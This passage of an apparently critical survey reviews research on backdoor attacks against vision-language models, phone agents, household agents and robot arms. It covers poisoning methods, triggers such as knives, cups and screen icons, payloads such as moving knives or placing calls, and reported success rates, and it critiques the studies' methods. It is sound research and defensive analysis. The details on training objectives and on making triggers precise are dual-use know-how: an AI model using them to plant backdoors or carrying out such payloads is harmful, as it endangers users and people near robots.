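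Like GLA's graffiti, the reflections in another attack on driving assistants exist only in edited images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, overlaid faint reflections of objects such as bicycles on the front-camera image. The attack delays the poisoned model's answer by making it write a long, irrelevant passage first.

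With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the text. In one case the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. A model that normally writes 177 words is already too slow for emergency decisions, and a simple length limit would stop the longer answers. The paper reports identical scores for two different payload texts at three of the four poison rates tested, so its figures need checking.

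Physical tests are more common for lane detectors, which are networks that find lane markings and don't process language. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) used a pair of traffic cones as the trigger. For *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) photographed real cones in four closed-road environments by day and night. The attacker in their study poisons 10% of the training data and knows which detector the victim will use. The payload shifts the detected lanes sideways by 60 pixels.

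On 100 photographs, the attack success rate was 57%, compared with 74% in digital tests that used a patch of mud as the trigger. If Liao and colleagues scored the photographs the same way as the digital images, the 57% is a share of points along the lane lines, not of photographs. Simulated rain, blur and occlusion lowered it to between 45% and 49%. The drop from digital to real images suggests that tests on edited images can overstate an attack's success on the road, although the two tests used different triggers.

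*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) used a poisoned lane detector to control a Jetbot, a small open-source robot, as it drove along a lane in an indoor test area. An attack counted as a success if the robot left the lane. The attack worked from different camera angles and in bright light. The test shows that wrong lane predictions can steer a vehicle off course, but the robot moved at 1 km/h, and the test does not show what would happen at road speed or when other systems could intervene.

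## Visual triggers in household agents, robot arms and phone assistants: BEAT and related work

A backdoor in the lane-following robot could only affect its steering, but one in a household agent could make it pick up a knife, and one in a phone assistant could make it place a call or send a photograph.

Such a backdoor also has to work under harder conditions than one in a chat assistant. A chat assistant receives a single picture, in which the attacker can control how the trigger looks. An agent moving through a flat may see the same vase from across the room, from above, or half hidden behind a lamp. The payload is also longer than a planted sentence, because carrying a knife to another room takes many actions, and each action changes what the camera shows next. If each step of a nine-step payload worked 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole payload would work only $0.97^9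 \approx 76\%$ of the time.

### A knife on the worktop: BEAT

In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in household agents built on vision-language models. At each step the model receives the user's instruction, a record of its earlier actions and the current camera frame, and writes the next command, such as "find an apple". A simulator carries out the command and returns a new frame. The attacker controls training and publishes the backdoored model as an ordinary fine-tuned model.

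BEAT uses two simulated household benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger is a kitchen knife and the payload is to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase and the payload is to pick it up and drop it on the floor. Successful payloads took nine steps on average.

To make the poisoned examples, Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger object in many rooms and positions and had a model start an ordinary chore. When the object first came into view, a script took over and carried out the payload. They fine-tuned the agents on a mix of these examples and successful chores from scenes without the object. The agents learned the payload but often started it when no trigger was visible, in up to 81.3% of ordinary runs.

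Contrastive trigger learning is a second training stage that addresses this. For each poisoned run, the researchers replayed the same actions in the same room without the trigger object. This gave them two frames with the same history, $v_+$ with the object and $v_-$ without it. They then used preference training, as in DPOison-VL but with actions in place of answers, to make the model prefer the attacker's action given $v_+$ and the ordinary action given $v_-$.

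The pairing forces the model to look for the object. Let $m$ be the margin by which training has raised the model's preference for the ordinary action over the attacker's. If the model ignored the difference between the two frames, the margin would be $m$ for the pair with $v_-$ and $-m$ for the pair with $v_+$, and the combined preference loss would be

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) - \log\sigma(-\beta m) \;\ge\; 2\log 2$$

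The loss can fall below $2\log 2$ only if the model responds differently to the two frames. Another term keeps the preferred action likely in absolute terms. The researchers also mixed in ordinary examples so that the model could still do chores.

Each cell below gives the share of ordinary chores completed, then the ASR, then the false activation rate.

| Model and benchmark | Chores completed after clean fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning on poisoned data | With contrastive trigger learning |
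|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniGibson | 17% | 10% / 47.6% / 7.0% | 18% / 77.9% / 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ALFRED | 32% | 17% / 40.2% / 22.5% | 34% / 59.2% / 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, OmniGibson | 19% | 11% / 46.5% / 50.0% | 23% / 74.1% / 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, ALFRED | 24% | 16% / 69.0% / 81.3% | 26% / 80.8% / 0% |
| GPT-4o, OmniGibson | 27% | 23% / 32.4% / 10.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, ALFRED | 36% | 14% / 55.8% / 19.5% | not tested |

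Contrastive learning, the second training stage, raised the ASR by 12 to 30 points and removed the false activations. It also restored the agents' ordinary performance, probably because they no longer dropped chores to carry out the payload. Without the first stage, it still prevented false activations, but the agent completed only 3% to 4% of ordinary chores. Contrastive learning teaches the agent when to switch tasks, but the agent learns how to do them in the first stage.

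The agents carry out the payload far more often than they finish an ordinary chore. The payload is one fixed routine that the model practised in every poisoned run, while the ordinary tests cover 39 different tasks in OmniGibson and 98 in ALFRED. A real attack would require a victim to deploy an agent that fails two out of three chores.

The zeros in the last column also do not rule out false activations. Each comes from at most 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6% per chore. At that rate, an agent doing ten chores a day would act on the backdoor about once every three days without having seen the object. These rates are per chore, so they are not comparable with BadVLMDriver's, which are per camera frame.

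The OmniGibson benchmark draws labelled boxes around relevant objects, which made the knife easier for the model to find. ALFRED's images had no boxes, and most failed attacks there happened because the backdoor did not activate, often when the vase was small or partly hidden. Zhan and colleagues also put knives in unlikely places such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets, and the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time. This test covered only 27 tasks, and the figure does not measure how often the agent completed the payload.

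The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which did not support preference training with images. At first the attack failed completely, even with as much poisoned data as clean data. It worked only after a second round of training that focused on the moments when the trigger appears.

The backdoor is easy to notice in use. Most kitchens contain a knife, so the owner would probably see the payload on the first day. In one example, the agent also writes that it sees a knife and that this satisfies a "KNIFE law", so anyone who read its logs would find the rule.

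### Altered screenshots with untouched text: VIBMA

*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes VIBMA, an attack on phone agents in which the attacker can only add training examples, whereas BEAT's attacker trains the whole model. A phone agent reads a screenshot and a request, then writes an action, such as tapping a button, with a short explanation. Developers often fine-tune these agents on small sets of screenshots collected from users, which gives an attacker a chance to add poisoned examples.

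The attacker changes only the pixels of some training screenshots. The requests, actions and explanations stay correct, and the trigger does not appear in the training data.

As in DPOison-VL, the attacker alters pixels so that correctly labelled examples push the model's weights in a chosen direction. Here the direction comes from one malicious example, such as a screenshot containing the trigger, paired with an action that uploads a photograph. The attacker computes the gradient $g_t$ that training on this example would produce, but never puts the example into the dataset. They then adjust ordinary screenshots until their average gradient $\bar g_p$ points the same way, which means minimising

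$$1 - \cos(g_t,\ \bar g_p)$$

which is zero when the two directions match. The developer's model then moves as if it had trained on the malicious example.

The push weakens as the model learns the correct answers to the altered screenshots, because their gradients shrink, and so does their effect on the malicious example. The attacker also computes the gradients on the starting model, whose weights change during fine-tuning. Both points may help explain why VIBMA needs so much poison, by default 20% of the training set. Reducing that to 10% lowered the ASR from 87.4% to 80.5%.

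Wang and colleagues tested four payloads with three triggers: a small bar near the bottom of the screen, a small ball that can appear anywhere, and a faint picture of a popular character over the whole screenshot. They used two public collections of Android screens, RICO and AITW. The ranges below cover the three triggers.

| Payload | ASR, RICO | Ordinary screens handled correctly, RICO | ASR, AITW | Ordinary screens handled correctly, AITW |
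|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the time without being asked | 93–95% | 94–96% | 89–90% | 90–91% |
| Upload a photograph | 87–91% | 88–92% | 83–87% | 84–90% |
| Call a contact after the user has said not to call anyone | 83–88% | 86–91% | 80–84% | 80–90% |
| Open the settings when the user only asked what is on the screen | 77–83% | 75–87% | 72–75% | 69–72% |

An agent fine-tuned without poison handled 98.3% of RICO screens and 93.3% of AITW screens correctly. Compared with this baseline, the attack reduces correct handling only slightly when the payload is harmless, but the settings payload cut it by 21 to 24 points on AITW, a drop that any developer who tested the agent would see. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the extra errors were the payload appearing without the trigger, so the false activation rate is unknown.

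The threat model describes a small number of poisoned examples, but 20% of the training set is a small number only if the set itself is small. One busy contributor could supply 100 of an app developer's 500 user-submitted screenshots, but is unlikely to supply 20,000 of 100,000. The attacker also needs the same starting model as the developer, and the main experiments report no results for a mismatch.

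The attacker also has to get the trigger onto the victim's screen. The small ball could appear in an advertisement or a picture in a chat, and it worked in the corner, in the centre and on top of a button. To show the faint full-screen picture, the attacker would need some control over what the phone displays.

Wang and colleagues describe agents running in real or emulated apps, but their ASR is the share of triggered screenshots for which the model writes the attacker's action. They report no calls placed or photographs sent from a physical phone. They also report ASRs of 82.9% and 87.4% in two tests of what seems to be the same set-up, so differences of a few points mean little.

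### Two training stages for a robot arm: BadVLA

The household agents write commands that a simulator carries out, while a vision-language-action model controls a robot's movement directly. OpenVLA, a widely used open model of this type, takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven numbers per step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

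In *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a firm that a customer pays to train such a model. When the trigger appears, the arm stops doing its task, but the attacker does not choose what it does instead.

In the first stage, the attacker trains the perception part of the model, which turns images into features. For an ordinary input $i$, let $h_i$ be the features from the model in training, $r_i$ those from an untouched copy, and $h_i'$ the trained model's features for the same input with the trigger added. The loss is the average over all inputs of

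$$\|h_i-r_i\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\|h_i'-h_i\|^2$$

The first term keeps ordinary features close to their original values, and the second pushes triggered features away from ordinary ones, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. VL-Trojan's attacker had to design a trigger that a fixed encoder already separates from clean images, but here the attacker changes the encoder instead. The similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point the same way.

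In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest of the model on clean data alone. The rest learns good movements for ordinary features but gets no training on the region where triggered features now lie. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then drifts off its path and misses the object. Because no training example shows a bad movement, searching the demonstrations for suspicious actions would find nothing.

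Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA on the four task suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93.3% to 100% of tasks, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% for the original model. With a trigger, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve suite-trigger combinations and 5% in the other two. An unpoisoned model completed at least 93.3% with the same objects in view, so the objects alone did not cause the failures. A second model, SpatialVLA, also dropped to zero on three simpler tasks, though its rates are consistent with only ten trials per task. All the tests ran in simulation, including those of the mug and stick, which the paper calls physical triggers.

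The paper defines its own ASR as the performance lost when the trigger is present, multiplied by the share of ordinary performance that remains when it is absent. Two simpler poisoning methods therefore have an ASR of 0% even though the arm failed every triggered task, because they damaged the model so badly that it failed every ordinary task too.

One of those methods was plain data poisoning, with a patch on some images and random movements as the labels. It failed, but later evidence suggests that an attacker who can only poison the training data can still succeed against robot models. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on clean demonstrations plus demonstrations with a visual trigger, using the ordinary imitation objective without BadVLA's separate stages. The model still completed 86% to 98% of ordinary LIBERO tasks. With the trigger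 present, it closed its gripper at the wrong spot the attacker had chosen 80% to nearly 100% of the time. The random labels in BadVLA's comparison were probably a poor choice of poison.

### The state of a cup: FlowHijack

A red mug on the table is easy to spot and remove, but the triggers in *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) look like ordinary household clutter. Some are object states, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and others are part of the background, such as a potted plant or a person in a plaid shirt. The attacker fine-tunes a public model with altered losses and releases it as an improved version. In the main tests, five of the 50 demonstrations for each task are poisoned.

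The target is $\pi_0$, which produces movements by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a smooth sequence of movements. If $z$ is the noise and $A$ the correct movement, training uses points on the straight line between them,

$$A_s = sA + (1-s)z, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

and teaches the model to output the direction $A - z$ at each point. FlowHijack changes this direction on triggered inputs, but only for small $s$, the early part of the process. The attacker can aim at a fixed pose, which freezes the arm, or at the correct movement plus a small constant offset, which makes the hand miss. An extra loss keeps the size of the altered directions close to normal. Without it, the arm made jerky movements at about three times its usual peak speed, which a simple speed limit would catch.

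An and colleagues argue that a small early error grows as the model completes the movement, but the mathematics of flow matching suggests otherwise in the simplest case. If there is a single correct movement $A$, the exact direction at a point $x$ is $(A - x)/(1 - s)$, which always leads back to $A$. Suppose the hand should move 10 cm, the noise starts at 0, and the attack steers towards 14 cm for the first half. The process is then at 7 cm instead of 5 cm. The exact direction for the second half is $(10 - 7)/0.5 = 6$, which adds 3 cm and ends at the correct 10 cm. The attack's success therefore suggests that the early training also changes the later directions when the trigger is present. This is plausible because the attack's training never shows the model the correct movement for a triggered image.

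The table gives results for the object-state triggers and the small-offset payload. An and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack.

| LIBERO suite | Tasks completed, original model | Tasks completed, backdoored model without trigger | Tasks failed with trigger, FlowHijack | Tasks failed with trigger, adapted BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 85.2% | 82.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% |
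| Goal | 95.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 98.8% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| Spatial | 96.8% | 96.0% | 91.1% | 13.4% |

FlowHijack's advantage comes almost entirely from two suites. On the other two, LIBERO-10 and Object, the version of BadVLA that An and colleagues adapted to $\pi_0$ does nearly as well, at 62% and 69%. They suggest that BadVLA does poorly because an upside-down cup has features close to those of an upright one, and the model has learned to treat them alike, but this doesn't explain its results on LIBERO-10 and Object.

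The original model already fails 14.8% of LIBERO-10 tasks, so the attack accounts for about 50 of the 64 percentage points of failure there. An and colleagues do not report how well the original model performs with the trigger objects in view, a control that the BadVLA experiments included.

The backdoor seems to respond to the cup's state and not to the cup itself. On the Goal suite, the backdoored models failed about 10% of the time when the cup was upright or on its side, compared with 100% when it was upside down and 2% to 6% with no trigger at all. An upright cup may therefore occasionally activate the backdoor, or it may just be in the way. Accidental activation is likely anyway, because people in many kitchens leave cups upside down to drain, but an owner might mistake a few missed grasps for ordinary clumsiness.

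### Real arms, and failures the attacker chooses

An and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical Franka arm. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks, five in a desk scene and five in a kitchen scene. In one case, a white bag in the background made the arm stop short of an ink bottle. In another, the arm missed a bowl when a nearby cup had its lid on. They write that the backdoored models consistently failed when the trigger was present, but give no success rates or numbers of trials.

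Liu and colleagues give figures for a real arm. They object that earlier work counts any failure by the robot as a successful attack, and they require a specific failure instead. The gripper must close too early, grasp to one side, open too early or release in the wrong place, within a set distance of the point the attacker chose. Plain training with a visual trigger taught the two misplaced actions fairly well but mostly failed on the two mistimed ones. Early closing, for example, worked in 0% to 60% of simulated trials with this training, depending on the suite.

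They trace the problem to poisoned demonstrations differing only slightly from clean ones. In their example, the trigger is present throughout but only 23 consecutive movements change, so the model learns from most of the training data to ignore the trigger. Their solution, which resembles BEAT's matched frames, is to pair each poisoned demonstration with its clean version and train the model on the difference between the two movements.

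On a ROKAE arm, in 30 trials per condition, the attacker's chosen failure occurred 93% to 100% of the time, and the arm still completed its two ordinary tasks 93% and 100% of the time. The attacker controls the training, as in BadVLA and FlowHijack, but the triggers in these trials were harmless-looking phrases at the start of the instruction. An and colleagues had ruled out text triggers after finding that the clean $\pi_0$ put a bowl on a plate even when the word "bowl" was missing from the instruction. Evidently, a model can still learn to respond to a planted phrase even if it can do a task with a word missing from the instruction. Neither study gives a success rate for image triggers on a physical arm.

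## Attacks compared side by side and on unfamiliar data

Success rates measured with different models, payloads and amounts of poison don't necessarily show which attack is stronger. *BackdoorVLM* compares twelve attacks under common conditions on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The training data combines 20,000 clean examples from COCO captions, VQAv2 questions and LLaVA's own instruction data with about 200 poisoned examples, a poison rate of about 1%. Training updates the language backbone and the projector while the vision encoder stays frozen.

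### Text triggers, image triggers and both together

Three of the attacks put the trigger in the user's question, as one rare word, several rare words or a whole sentence. On both models, these text triggers had an ASR of at least 97.6% for four of the five payloads. For the fifth, the swapped concept, in which the model calls a car a banana, the ASR ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%.

Image triggers were much less reliable unless they covered the whole picture, and some that did still failed. Each cell below gives the ASR on LLaVA-1.5, then on Qwen2.5-VL, at a poison rate of 1%.

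| Image trigger | Refusal | Inserted text | Harmful answer | Swapped concept | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise | 0.0% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image (SIG) | 0.0% / 14.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 34.6% | 25.1% / 23.4% | 8.6% / 4.5% |
| Cartoon blended over the whole image (Blended) | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |
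| One complete image (simplified ImgTrojan) | 99.9% / 94.9% | not tested | 99.7% / 100.0% | not tested | 98.9% / 79.1% |

The original LLaVA-1.5 already complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests, so neither the wave pattern's 31.0% nor the patch's 32.3% is evidence of a working backdoor. The original Qwen2.5-VL complied with only 7.5%. After poisoning with the patch, it complied with 37.2% of requests when the patch was present and 15.4% when it was absent, so the patch did have an effect on that model.

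The zeros in the table show that 200 poisoned examples were too few for the wave pattern and the patch under this training schedule. With about 1,000 poisoned examples, or 5%, the wave pattern's ASR for refusals on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 0.0% to 98.8%, and the patch's from 0.0% to 99.0%. At 1%, training for more passes through the data also raised the patch's ASR. The developers attribute the wave pattern's failure to the models' robustness to triggers in image frequencies, but their own results at the higher poison rate suggest otherwise.

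Four further attacks combine a text trigger with an image trigger, and in most cases the text trigger accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. VL-Trojan made LLaVA-1.5 refuse on 100% of inputs with both triggers, 100% with the text trigger alone, and 0.0% with the image trigger alone. When the payload was a refusal, inserted text or a harmful answer, no attack's image trigger alone had an ASR above 3.6% on either model. The image trigger helped more when the payload concerned the picture itself. With MABA*, an attack described below, the swapped-concept payload on LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 47.7% with the text trigger alone and 62.5% with both triggers.

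In the poisoned data, the word and the patch always appear together. Once the model learns that the word predicts the payload, its loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the patch as well.

An attacker can make the backdoor depend on the image half of the trigger by adding training examples that contain only one half, paired with ordinary answers. With VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5, this cut the typed half's ASR for inserted text from 100.0% to 0.2%, while both halves together still reached 96.8%. The method failed with the plain noise patch, where the typed half alone had an ASR of 42.6% and both halves together had 45.6%.

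The developers take this as more evidence that text overwhelms images, but a simpler explanation is that the plain patch barely changes the frozen encoder's output. An example with both the patch and the word would then look the same to the model as one with only the word. With equal numbers of each in training, the model should give the payload about half the time, which is close to what happened. The rates for refusals (79.1% and 81.7%) are further from half but still nearly the same with and without the patch. VL-Trojan's optimised patch gives the model a signal it can use.

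### Poison from paintings, tests on photographs

BackdoorVLM trained and tested its models on similar everyday photographs, but someone who publishes a poisoned dataset may not know what pictures users will take. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025), Liang, Liang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the training and test images differ. Their main target was OpenFlamingo, and the payload was again a banana.

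They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style, poisoned 5% of them, and tuned the model on the result. They then put the same triggers on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K. They score each attack by how much of its strength survives:

$$G = \min\left(\frac{\text{ASR after the shift}}{\text{ASR without the shift}},\; 1\right)$$

The formula printed in the paper has a reversed sign and would give the top score to any attack that got weaker, but the tabulated scores fit this ratio. Dividing the ASR under the shift by these scores gives the approximate ASR without it, shown in the second column below. All rates are for COCO.

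| Trigger | No shift (approximate) | Trained on Expressionist images | Trained on Realist images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture blended over the whole image (Blended) | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Patch optimised on the victim model (Dual-Key) | 77% | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| Change to the image's low frequencies | 70% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Pattern generated separately for each image | 54% | 32.7% | 7.5% |
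| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | above 55% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Warping and frequency changes look different on each image because they alter the image itself. Warping bends brushstrokes in a painting and window frames in a photograph, and a model that has learned to recognise the first may not recognise the second. Blended overlays the same picture on every image, so the signal changes little between styles.

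A fixed appearance isn't enough, though, because the patch also looks the same every time and still lost most of its strength. Liang and colleagues inspected which parts of the image influenced the model and found that the patch had some influence, but the rest of the image had more. Every patch in the training data appeared on a restyled image, so the model was never trained to respond to the patch on any other kind of image. Blended has an advantage because it partly obscures the whole image, leaving the model less of the original content to rely on.

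When Liang and colleagues mixed ordinary pictures into the training set, the patch kept a high attack success rate until restyled pictures made up about 90% of the set. A developer who adds photographs from elsewhere to a poisoned collection might therefore undo much of the protection the mismatch gave.

They conclude that Realist images hurt the attacks more because those images differ more from the originals. But their measure of that difference is about 0.60 for both styles, on a scale from 0 to 1. A later table also swaps the two styles' results for Dual-Key, so it isn't clear which style is harder for attackers.

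Changes to the text mattered less. Triggers made of rare symbols kept working when a language model shortened or expanded the training questions, but a trigger based on writing style did not. Shortening or expanding the training answers raised the ASR of most attacks.

A backdoor can become less effective when the test images come from a different dataset, even if both datasets contain everyday photographs. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) optimised triggers and poisoned models using Flickr30K, then tested them on COCO. Blended still had an ASR of 99.6% on LLaVA-1.5, but only 45.0% on MiniGPT-v2 and 3.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. On MiniGPT-v2 it had reached 98.0% when the test images also came from Flickr30K. Blended was robust in Liang and colleagues' tests, but that result doesn't carry over to every model.

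### MABA: covering the evidence for the right answer

Liang and colleagues designed MABA (multimodal attribution backdoor attack) to make a smaller trigger work across different kinds of image. The trigger is a yellow oval blended into part of the image. To place it, the attacker uses an attribution method, which estimates how much each region of an image supports a given answer. The attacker runs the method once with the correct answer and once with the payload, then puts the oval on regions that support the correct answer but not the payload.

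If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the payload is "banana", the oval would probably go over the dog. This should make the model less likely to write "dog" and more likely to rely on the trigger. A combined version, MABA*, also adds symbols next to important words in the question.

Averaged over three models and both styles, MABA had a score $G$ of 0.682, compared with 0.318 for the plain patch. MABA* scored 0.834, compared with 0.638 for Dual-Key. Plain Blended scored highest, at 0.986, but Liang and colleagues argue for MABA on the grounds that Blended's pattern covers the whole image and is easier to see. On BLIP-2, MABA scored only 0.21 and 0.26 under the two styles. The plain patch averaged 0.475 there, with 0.94 under one style and 0.01 under the other.

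Liang and colleagues also report a 97% success rate at a poison rate of 0.2%, in a separate test with 350,000 training examples, about 700 of them poisoned. They write that all the attacks they compared, including Blended and the plain patch, reached up to 97%. The result is therefore not particular to MABA, and some attacks may have scored lower.

It is more useful as evidence about how much poison an attack needs. In BackdoorVLM, adding a plain patch to 200 of 20,000 examples failed to plant a refusal backdoor in LLaVA-1.5. Here a plain patch worked at a fifth of that rate, but with more than three times as many poisoned examples. The comparison is loose because the models and payloads differ, but it suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

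### Near-copies of the trigger

A backdoor with a high ASR and a false activation rate near zero can still respond to many inputs that its attacker did not mean to trigger it. Chang, Kanhere and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, call this trigger leakage and measure it with the neighbour leakage rate, the share of inputs with a near-copy of the trigger that produce the payload.

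They tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 question-answering examples and taught it to answer "clown" whenever the trigger was in the picture. The triggers were a small emoji-like icon, an optimised patch, and a short string of text drawn into the image. For each one they made two near-copies, such as a string with a letter changed. These are the results at a poison rate of 3%, or about 60 examples:

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | ASR | False activation rate | Leakage, two near-copies |
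|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | 72.4% | 99.4% | 1.4% | 99.2% and 99.6% |
| Text drawn in the image | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% | 90.4% and 94.4% |
| Optimised patch | 27.2% | 79.8% | 64.2% | 82.4% and 78.8% |

Near-copies of the icon worked as well as the icon itself. The patch failed differently, because the model answered "clown" to most images whether or not they carried a trigger. At 1%, neither the triggers nor the near-copies worked.

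Leakage makes a backdoor much easier to stumble on. Suppose an app handles 10,000 photographs a day and 500 of them contain something like the attacker's icon. A tester who applied the 1.4% false activation rate to all of them would expect 140 stray payloads a day. If 99.6% of the look-alikes triggered the backdoor, there would be about 630. A tester also wouldn't need to guess the exact trigger, because a similar image would usually activate the backdoor.

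To find out why this happens, Chang and colleagues compared the model's image features after the projector. Adding the true string or a near-copy to a picture shifted the features in almost the same direction, so the language backbone received similar inputs for both. The clean examples contained no near-copies, so the backbone was not trained to treat the two differently. Poisoning more of the data widened the range of strings that activated the backdoor. When 30% of the examples were poisoned, strings nine edits (inserted, deleted or replaced letters) away from the trigger still produced the payload more than half the time.

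An attacker can narrow the backdoor by adding close negative examples, which show a near-copy of the trigger with the correct answer. Chang and colleagues fixed the share of true-trigger examples at 10% and varied the number of negatives, whose strings were one edit away from the trigger. With half as many negatives as true-trigger examples, the payload almost disappeared once a string was a few edits from the trigger. With equal numbers, only the exact string reliably produced it. An attacker who could only contribute data could add such negatives without mislabelling anything.

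Close negatives worked less well when the model had to write a robot's actions. In an image-editing task, they cut Qwen2.5-VL's leakage to strings one edit away from 76% to 0% for one trigger and 72% to 0% for another. In an object-handling task, they cut the stronger trigger's ASR from 96% to 72%, but strings one edit away still activated the backdoor 72% of the time, so it was weaker but still imprecise. Nearly all these rates are multiples of 4 percentage points, which would fit 25 test inputs each, so small differences mean little.

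A similar problem appears when one model has several backdoors. Wang and colleagues planted four triggers, each with its own payload, in LLaVA-1.5. When the triggers were four wave patterns, the model gave the right payload on 27.9% of triggered Flickr30K images and another trigger's payload on 69.4%. It nearly always detected a wave pattern but chose the right payload little more often than chance. Their own attack optimises all the triggers together so that each produces a separate group of image features, and with it the model gave the right payload 98.1% of the time.

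### Which success rates can be compared

The same attack can produce almost any success rate when other researchers rerun it.

| Attack | Low result | High result | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG on LLaVA-1.5 | 0.0% in *BackdoorVLM* | 93.3% in *MTAttack* | Payload and training set |
| VL-Trojan on Qwen2.5-VL | 4.0% in *MTAttack* | 99.5% in *MTAttack* | Flickr30K or COCO images |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% in *BackdoorVLM* | 83.3% in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) | Model, task and possibly the attack itself |

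Shadowcast is the most extreme case. BackdoorVLM used it to swap the concept "car" for "banana" and explains the 0.0% by noting that the attack was designed for swaps between similar concepts. The 83.3% comes from BLIP-2. Some researchers also change the attack to fit their tests. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives it a trigger as large as the whole image, though the original has no trigger. Two papers that list "Shadowcast" in their tables may therefore have tested different attacks.

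VL-Trojan's 4.0% suggests that its backdoor narrowly failed to form. When Wang and colleagues planted two triggers in the same data instead of one, doubling the number of poisoned images, the model gave one of the two payloads on 89% of triggered images. Near such a threshold, a small change in the data or a different random start could determine whether the backdoor forms, so a single training run is weak evidence that one attack beats another.

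Success rates can be compared when the researchers used the same model, payload, scoring rule, training schedule and amount of poison. This is mostly true within one column of BackdoorVLM's results for one model, so we can say that Blended planted a refusal in LLaVA-1.5 with less poison than the patch needed. But BadVLMDriver's 92% on balloon photographs and VL-Trojan's 99.8% on captions come from different tests, so the gap is not evidence that VL-Trojan is the stronger attack. Even within BackdoorVLM, a high rate for a combined trigger is little evidence of how well the image half works alone.

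A fair comparison also needs a control model tuned on the same data without poison. BackdoorVLM instead uses the untuned model as its baseline, which makes every attack appear to improve captioning. Qwen2.5-VL's caption score rose from 37.6 before tuning to between 136 and 139 after each poisoned tuning run, because tuning on COCO captions taught it to write in their style.

Testing triggers on a clean model matters most when the triggers are optimised, since these might fool a clean model too. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), each trigger encodes a caption that the attacker wants the poisoned model to produce. The researchers also tested the triggers on a clean model, where they did not activate the behaviour.

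Beyond the control, researchers need to report:

- the number of poisoned examples and the size of the clean set;
- which parts of the model they trained, and for how many passes;
- the ASR for each half of a combined trigger;
- the false activation rate on ordinary inputs and on near-copies of the trigger;
- results on images unlike the training images;
- the number of test inputs, and the spread over several training runs.

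## Which part of the model holds the backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor wants to know which part of the assistant to inspect or replace. Most of the relevant experiments train one part, freeze the others and check whether the model learns the backdoor. These experiments show where an attacker can plant a backdoor, but not which part holds it when a developer fine-tunes the projector and the backbone together on poisoned data, which is the usual case.

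The projector or the backbone could hold a backdoor alone, but training them together can make the backdoor depend on both. As a toy example, suppose the payload appears once the product of a projector weight $a$ and a backbone weight $b$ reaches 3, and both weights start at 1. If training can change only the projector, it has to raise $a$ to 3. If training can change both, it raises each to about 1.7. Restoring the original projector then brings the product down to 1.7, and the backdoor stops working. Restoring the original backbone would have the same effect.

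When a developer keeps the encoder frozen, poisoned training examples can alter only the projector and the backbone. A backdoor in the encoder must therefore come from someone who trained or altered the encoder.

*BackdoorVLM* reports that fine-tuning almost any major component of a vision-language model can plant a backdoor. The attacks it lists range from TrojVLM, which trains only the connecting module, to BadToken, which trains the whole model.

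### A tampered vision encoder

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tampered only with the encoder. Their attack, BadVision, makes the encoder give every triggered image nearly the same features as one target image the attacker chose. The attacker starts with a public encoder and 5,000 ordinary photographs, and needs no knowledge of the assistants that others will build on the encoder.

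The attack has two stages. The attacker first leaves the encoder alone and searches for one faint pattern, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255, that moves the features of any photograph towards those of the target. Starting with such a pattern means that the encoder's weights have to change less later. The attacker then fixes the pattern and fine-tunes the encoder. If $g$ is the original encoder, $g'$ the altered one, $\tau$ the trigger and $I^*$ the target image, this training raises the sum of three similarities, averaged over the photographs:

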